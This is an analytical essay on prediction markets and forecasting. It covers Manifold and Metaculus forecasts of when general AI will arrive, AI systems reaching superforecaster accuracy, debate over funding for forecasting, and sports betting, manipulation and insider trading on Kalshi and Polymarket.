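Manifold, which three founders started in December 2021, lets users bet play money on questions that other users write, such as whether a date will go well, and each question's author decides the answer. In its launch post, Manifold Markets credited grants from Alexander and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and admitted that the founders had no background in prediction markets. One of them, Grugett, recalls that everyone they told except Alexander, who saw the value, thought it was crazy to let authors settle their own questions. The launch post does not mention Hanson,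 although it suggests using conditional markets to choose between options, as he had proposed in 1996. The founders' own account therefore supports a debt to Alexander, and at most an indirect one to Hanson.

Manifold authors who settle their own questions can cheat by betting through a second account. The site's founders expected reputation to limit this, and some users opened markets on whether another author would judge fairly. But outsiders can't check the answers to some questions, such as whether an author enjoyed moving to Miami. Hanson's proposals for science relied on claims that outsiders could verify, and Manifold dropped that requirement to make questions easy to ask.

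Small forecasting experiments had little funding at first. *Forecasting newsletter looking back at 2021* includes a remark that $40,000 from Alexander's grants programme felt like a significant part of all the funding for them. Larger platforms soon received much more. By August 2022, according to the EA Forum, Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. In 2023, Hanson attended Manifest, a conference on prediction markets held by Manifold.

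### When will general AI arrive?

The forecasts that effective altruists and rationalists cite most concern AI timelines, the dates at which AI will reach stated levels of ability. On 18 January 2020 the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A harder question on "general AI" followed that August. To resolve it, a single system must do all of the following, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI:

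- pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine
- assemble a complicated model car, or show equivalent robotic skill
- score at least 75% on every subject of MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt

In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, only six weeks earlier than the median in October 2025. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The forecast date for general AI has moved much more. The first two estimates below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the others from Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and archived copies of it.

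| Date of estimate | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The middle half of the latest forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Over the past year the median has moved two and a half years earlier, but this mostly reverses a move to later dates during 2025.

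The forecast date depends at least as much on the question's criteria as on forecasters' general views about AI. Language models have improved fastest at exams and programming, so the date may now depend largely on when a system can assemble the model car. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the system that resolves the question being less capable than what the market's creator would call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

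Other groups forecast different milestones and get very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, regularly surveys experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lee also discusses the annual *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

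### Why distant dates distort prices

A real-money market would not necessarily forecast dates better. At 5% interest, a dollar certain to arrive in ten years is worth about 61 cents today (1/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.614). If a market pays no interest on stakes, traders have no reason to pay more than that for a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years, and anyone who reads the price as a probability will see about 61% instead of 100%.

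Unlikely events can look too likely for the same reason. Suppose every trader puts the chance of an event within ten years at 5%, and the contracts pay out at the end. A "yes" contract is worth 3 cents (5% of 61 cents), and a "no" contract is worth 58 cents (95% of 61 cents). But the exchange sells and redeems the pair for $1, so the two prices must add up to $1. Buying "no" makes sense only if "yes" costs more than 42 cents, and buying "yes" makes sense only if it costs less than 3 cents. Traders therefore have no reason to correct a "yes" price anywhere between 3 and 42 cents.

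An exchange can remove this distortion by paying interest or by keeping the stakes in an index fund, as Hanson and Fox did in effect. Interest can't fix another problem, which is that money may be worth little to the winners if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone. Hanson had already allowed for this exception in 1990. Metaculus users stake nothing, so they lose no interest, but they may wait decades for a score. The question on weakly general AI has a final deadline of 1 January 2200.

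The large commercial exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly avoid distant dates. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus analyzed both in Asterisk (2026) and counted dozens of AI markets with about $25 million in trading, mainly on which company would have the top model on a given date. He judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI, for example, covers too short a period to guide a decision and relies on a ranking in which the public votes for the answers it prefers.

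### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

On AI progress, both have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the institute's expert panel with what happened. Todd sits on the panel and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members, but he also underestimated the two benchmarks in this table:

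| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

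The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one in 2026.

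These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who forecast this way would have been wrong on most of the questions, so the table shows something closer to one large error than four separate ones. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The record is a reason to expect the panel's 2050 date to move earlier, but a weaker one than the benchmark scores alone would be, because the panel's definition of AGI covers most office work and its cost.

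### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have meanwhile become good at forecasting most other things. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. The best system, Cassi AI's, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models.

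The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and used statistics to extend the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were therefore being measured against superforecasters' old answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found another weakness, which is that a program could do well on questions from prediction markets by copying the current price, which the benchmark gives to entrants. None of the 527 entrants, including human superforecasters, reliably beat that price.

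Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which AI systems and ten of its best human forecasters answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the humans beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. The best human forecasters may therefore still have a small advantage, but an organisation that can't hire them can now get forecasts of similar quality at short notice.

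That matters for Hanson's programme because AI could supply conditional forecasts without the trouble of refunding called-off bets. Alexander reports that when the institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Forecasting what a decision would cause is harder still, for the same reasons it is hard with decision markets. An AI could make about a thousand forecasts of an outcome, one for every combination of ten background conditions, and then compare cases that differ only in the decision. The institute is testing such estimates in Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike with an election, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

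### What the money bought

In 2026 a trader who had led Manifold's rankings for about a year argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year on Metaculus. He knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas other causes had freed hens from cages or saved lives with malaria nets. He suspected that forecasting survived because effective altruists and rationalists enjoy it.

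The Asterisk analysis reached a similar verdict on Metaculus, which its author once helped to run. In his view, the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". Well-calibrated means that events happened about as often as the probabilities implied. The site's conditional questions have found no regular users either. He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that older methods fell short. But he credits Metaculus with warning him about COVID-19 in time to cancel a trip in February 2020.

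The institute's chief executive replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials, but that he could not publish most of the details. His best public example was a call for better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The 2022 tournament had partly inspired the call, because forecasters expected most existing benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. He thought the institute should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure. He conceded that forecasting had achieved far less than he had long hoped, and that superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated AI.

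One critic answered that this defence depends almost entirely on the parts about AI, so funders should compare the institute with other work on AI safety, where it would face stiffer competition. The chief executive largely accepted that comparison. A harder objection to answer is that influence is valuable only if the forecasts are right. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. A reader who thought this estimate absurdly low suggested that the institute's advice might have made company policies worse.

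The benchmark case comes closest to meeting Hanson's own standard for the value of a forecast. It shows that a forecast helped change a decision, but not how much better the result was. For the confidential cases, the institute lets its funders judge the value, so outsiders have to rely on people who have already paid for the work. The institute could offer better evidence by recording, before it delivers a forecast, what the client intends to do. Once the matter is no longer secret, it could publish a comparison with what the client did.

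## Betting markets at commercial scale: accuracy, gambling and insider trading

For most of the life of Hanson's blog, hardly anyone in the United States could legally bet real money on the questions that interested him. President Bush signed a law against internet gambling in October 2006, the month before Hanson began posting.

In May 2008 Hanson announced in the Overcoming Bias post *Lobbying for Prediction Markets* that he and other scholars had published a statement in the journal Science. Its 22 authors, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, asked US regulators for a safe harbour, meaning rules under which certain small markets would be clearly legal. Under the proposal, universities, think tanks and government agencies could run non-profit exchanges, and companies could run markets for their own staff. Each person could deposit only a modest sum, perhaps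 $2,000 a year. Contracts could cover politics, the environment or the economy, but presumably not sport, and the authors wanted rules that gambling markets could not easily meet. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had signed an earlier version, Litan, Zitzewitz and colleagues' *Statement on Prediction Markets* (2007).

### Would the rich rig the prices?

The journalist Matthew Yglesias objected that coal and oil companies might gladly lose money on climate markets if this weakened support for clean-energy laws. Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* that such companies would be good for the market. If the evidence justifies a price of 40 cents and a company pushes it up to 60, anyone who knows this can sell at 60 and expect to make 20 cents per contract. When traders expect manipulators, more of them will study the question to take that money. Hanson accepted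 that a particular manipulator may still move the price on a particular day, because other traders can't be sure that the manipulator knows nothing, but he claimed that prices are more accurate on average when people might want to manipulate them.

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) derived the title's claim from a model in which other traders don't know what price the manipulator is aiming for. Laboratory experiments by Hanson and others supported it. But in their own experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that determined manipulators with enough money could stop a market from gathering information and could mislead people who relied on its prices. Hanson's mechanism needs informed traders with enough money to bet against the manipulator, so it is least reliable in markets where few people trade.

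### Kalshi and Polymarket

The exchanges that eventually succeeded are for-profit and much larger than the ones the Science statement described. Kalshi opened in the United States in July 2021. Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, operated offshore until a federal regulator licensed it in 2025. *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, by the economists Hanke and Koppl (2026), puts its value at $21 billion.

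Trading across prediction markets reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, according to figures from the investment firm a16z crypto, reported in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). This was 58% more than in September, and more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. But the figure is notional, meaning it counts each contract at the full amount it could pay. Someone who buys a $1 contract for 5 cents adds a dollar to the total. The difference is especially large for combination contracts, which are usually cheap because they pay only if several events all happen. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) attributes much of Polymarket's US growth in one week of September to these contracts, at a time when Kalshi had about 80% of all trading.

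Elections account for little of this. Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) counted $2.7 billion in trading on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, which included a presidential race. Trading on the two exchanges doubled between May and July 2026, and Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) attributes most of the increase to sport.

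Estimates of sport's share differ because they cover different months and categories. The most recent, in Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become* (2026), is roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi or Polymarket in July, with no method given. Two earlier estimates separate the exchanges:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | January 2026 | Sport on Kalshi, by monthly volume | 81% |
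| Astral Codex Ten | January 2026 | Sport on Polymarket | 37% |
| Asterisk | Early 2026 | Sport on Kalshi, by dollars traded | about 90% |
| Asterisk | Early 2026 | Sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections on Polymarket | over 80% |

Scott Alexander attributes the gap between the exchanges to regulation. US regulators allowed sports contracts but disliked bets on wars, so Kalshi concentrated on sports, while Polymarket could offer bets on geopolitics from offshore.

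### How much useful forecasting does the money buy?

The former Metaculus executive who wrote the Asterisk analysis examined about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges, nearly all from between January 2024 and 8 March 2026. He first removed categories that he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment and share prices, which left 13,500. He then used his own company's AI tools to sort these by purpose. He ended up with 6,797 markets that he judged potentially useful, of which 5,703 had settled. Most belong to four groups:

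| Purpose | Markets | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking risks, such as wars and epidemics | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Forecasting policy, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Interpreting news, through measures such as inflation | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Checking the claims of politicians and executives | 184 | $173 million |

A few popular topics account for much of this money. In the third group, 85% of the money was bet on US interest rates, which financial futures already forecast. He thinks the war and tariff markets are useful, and notes that in June 2025 traders gave a 58% chance of US strikes on Iran that week while many experts dismissed the idea. Health markets did much worse. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets drew an average of $8,000 each, and traders in one gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 shortly before the Omicron variant pushed cases past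 that number.

To measure accuracy, he compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled with what happened. One of his measures was the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A 35% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.35², or about 0.12. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship. He suggests that the most popular of these may attract people who know little about the subject, or that a few people may be betting most of the money.

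Trading in useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026. The median useful market shrank more, from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

The accuracy trend is the weaker result, because a run of harder questions would produce the same trend as worse forecasting. The author also decided which questions count as useful, and he sells AI forecasts that compete with these markets. But he applied the same filter to every month, so his choices don't easily explain why useful trading stayed flat while total trading soared. The study had too few matching questions to compare these exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold, so it can't show whether all this money has produced better forecasts than those on the older sites.

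In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson defended sports bettors by comparing them to people who buy hot dogs, who lower the cost of bread and so make ham sandwiches cheaper for others. He said sports betting likewise pays for software, sets legal precedents and makes customers familiar with the markets. That may eventually help markets on useful questions, but Asterisk's figures show little benefit to them so far.

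Hanson also said on the podcast that the industry is "a long way" from what he wants. Traders pay for today's exchanges, so the exchanges offer what traders enjoy. He still wants people who need a question answered to subsidise a market on it, as he proposed in 1990. In the Overcoming Bias post *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, he argued that a subsidised market needs no gamblers, though he granted that producing an answer may cost more than anyone will pay.

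### Should insiders trade?

Hanson has long worried about rules against insider trading. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson 2007), he wrote that these rules may encourage investment in companies but may also discourage those companies from trying prediction and decision markets. When critics complained about insiders on the new exchanges, he told Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, "You want them trading." He thinks the markets exist to inform decisions, so accurate prices matter most.

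Hanson would treat betting markets like journalism. In the Overcoming Bias post *Treat Info Institutions Alike*, he wrote that anyone who wants to ban officials from trading, for fear that they will reveal secrets, should also ban them from talking to reporters. He accepts that organisations may protect some secrets through contracts and the criminal law, but rejects a general duty on everyone to help them do so.

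The best-known case concerns the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026. Prosecutors allege that a soldier who helped plan it used classified information to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket and collected about $400,000. If so, he paid only about 8 cents for each $1 contract, and his bets presumably made the price more accurate. But a price that rises just before a secret raid is most useful to its targets. When the podcast's host raised this danger, Hanson replied that if the government restricts such bets, it should restrict journalists on the same subject in the same way. This comparison overlooks the financial incentive to bet, since sources don't usually make $400,000 by talking to a reporter.

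Someone can also profit by changing the report that decides a bet. Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and used maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to settle it. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the price was close to zero when, a few hours before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town under Russian control. Polymarket paid the "yes" bets, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the update "unapproved" and dismissed a staff member. Alexander guesses the winnings were around half a million dollars.

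Hanson's argument about price manipulators doesn't help here, because traders who knew the truth about Myrnohrad lost money by betting on it. If they had expected someone to alter the map, they would have had a reason to forecast the map instead of the war. On sabotage more broadly, Hanson says that journalism and academia also reward people for changing the world to suit their stories, and that betting markets do so more because they are more powerful. This concedes a good deal to the critics, since betting markets need special rules if their power to reward accuracy also rewards tampering.

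Hanke and Koppl trust prediction markets to forecast hurricanes, which no trader can influence, but not interest rates, which a few officials set. If those officials can bet, other traders will spend their effort guessing what the officials want instead of studying the economy.

Another objection is that ordinary traders will leave. Platypus Economics describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on words he was about to scroll for the president. Anyone who suspects that such a person is on the other side of a bet has good reason not to make it, and if enough people stay out, the market stops working. Hanson agrees that ordinary traders should leave. He cites the poker players' rule that if you can't see the fool at the table, it is you, and he expects fewer traders and more accurate prices.

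That is hard to reconcile with his defence of manipulators, in which uninformed money improves prices because it pays others to do research. If insiders drive that money away, the researchers lose their income too. This matters a lot for questions such as next year's inflation, where no insider knows the answer and the market depends on many people's research, but hardly at all when one person knows the answer and bets on it. A subsidy would solve the problem by replacing the uninformed traders' money with the sponsor's.

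The exchanges have sided with the critics, at least in their rules. By April 2026 both had barred politicians from betting on their own campaigns, athletes from betting on their own leagues, and employees from betting on contracts about their employers. Kalshi fined and suspended three candidates for federal office who had bet on their own races. The following day the Justice Department announced five felony charges against the soldier. Senators have also proposed banning government employees from these markets.

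The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the exchanges, has backed them against state governments that want to apply their own gambling laws. According to Santa Clara University, the commission has threatened to sue state regulators, and a single Trump appointee has been running it while its other four seats are vacant. Arizona brought a criminal case against Kalshi. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, has ties to both exchanges.

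### Second thoughts

Alexander had predicted in his column that large, lightly regulated markets on world events would revolutionise society. In January 2026 he wrote that such markets now existed and that he didn't feel revolutionised. He didn't blame their accuracy, and he thought the scandals were few for exchanges that settle thousands of markets a month. One of his explanations is that the exchanges list the wrong questions. People disagree about whether AI will be safe or whether building more homes will lower rents, and such questions are slow to settle, conditional or hard to judge. Another is that a change in probability from 20% to 40% may not alter many decisions.

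He was harsher about the gambling: "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad." In his defence, he said that in 2021 it hadn't seemed plausible that a government would keep its restrictions on sports betting but exempt prediction markets.

The economist behind Platypus Economics, whom one commenter addresses as Justin Wolfers, says he helped make the case for prediction markets in Science. He thinks part of the promise came true, because market odds beat the polls and pundits in 2024, but he calls the result "a backdoor sportsbook". As a teenager he worked for bookmakers at Australian racetracks, where he once placed a $5 bet for a colleague who didn't gamble. Six months later the colleague was betting thousands on a race and stealing from his family. The economist doesn't claim to know the right policy, but he would regulate to reduce insiders' advantage.

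Hanson replies that society lets people waste money on many kinds of fun, and he doubts sports betting is especially harmful. The New York City Council's early findings give some reason to disagree. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reported in November that the council's investigators found that young users had disproportionately large net losses and that some marketing to them was deceptive.

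### Can play money do the same job?

If forecasts were just as good without real money, society could have the information without most of the gambling. In the 1990s, when he wrote about the Foresight Exchange, Hanson expected real money to do much better. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money market NewsFutures, disagreed. After the row over the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market in 2003, he bet Wolfers a bottle of French wine against a Californian one that play money would forecast just as well.

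In *Prediction Markets* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared NewsFutures with the real-money exchange TradeSports on 208 American football games over fourteen weeks. They recorded each site's last price before noon on game day. They also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people.

| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
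| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average probability given to the losing team | 43.9% | 43.6% |
| Contest rank after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th |
| Contest rank at the end of the season | 8th | 6th |

None of the differences in accuracy between the two markets was statistically significant. The same test could detect small differences, since it showed that NewsFutures beat the average of the contestants' forecasts. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives influence to anyone who is rich, whereas NewsFutures players could build up a large balance only by forecasting well. NewsFutures wasn't entirely free of money either, since the best players could win prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

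Football is a favourable test for play money. Newspapers and bookmakers study every team, so players can find good information without being paid to look for it, as the paper acknowledges. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on other subjects.

In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber 2026), Servan-Schreiber compares his later market, Hypermind, with two real-money exchanges on four political events: Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination and election in 2016, and Emmanuel Macron's victory in 2017. Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair. However, four events is a small sample, and he chose them himself to compare his own company's product with its rivals. Across a larger sample of more than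 1,000 Hypermind questions, events happened about as often as the prices implied. That is good evidence that play money can produce reliable probabilities outside sport, but without real-money prices on the same questions, it can't show which kind of market is better.
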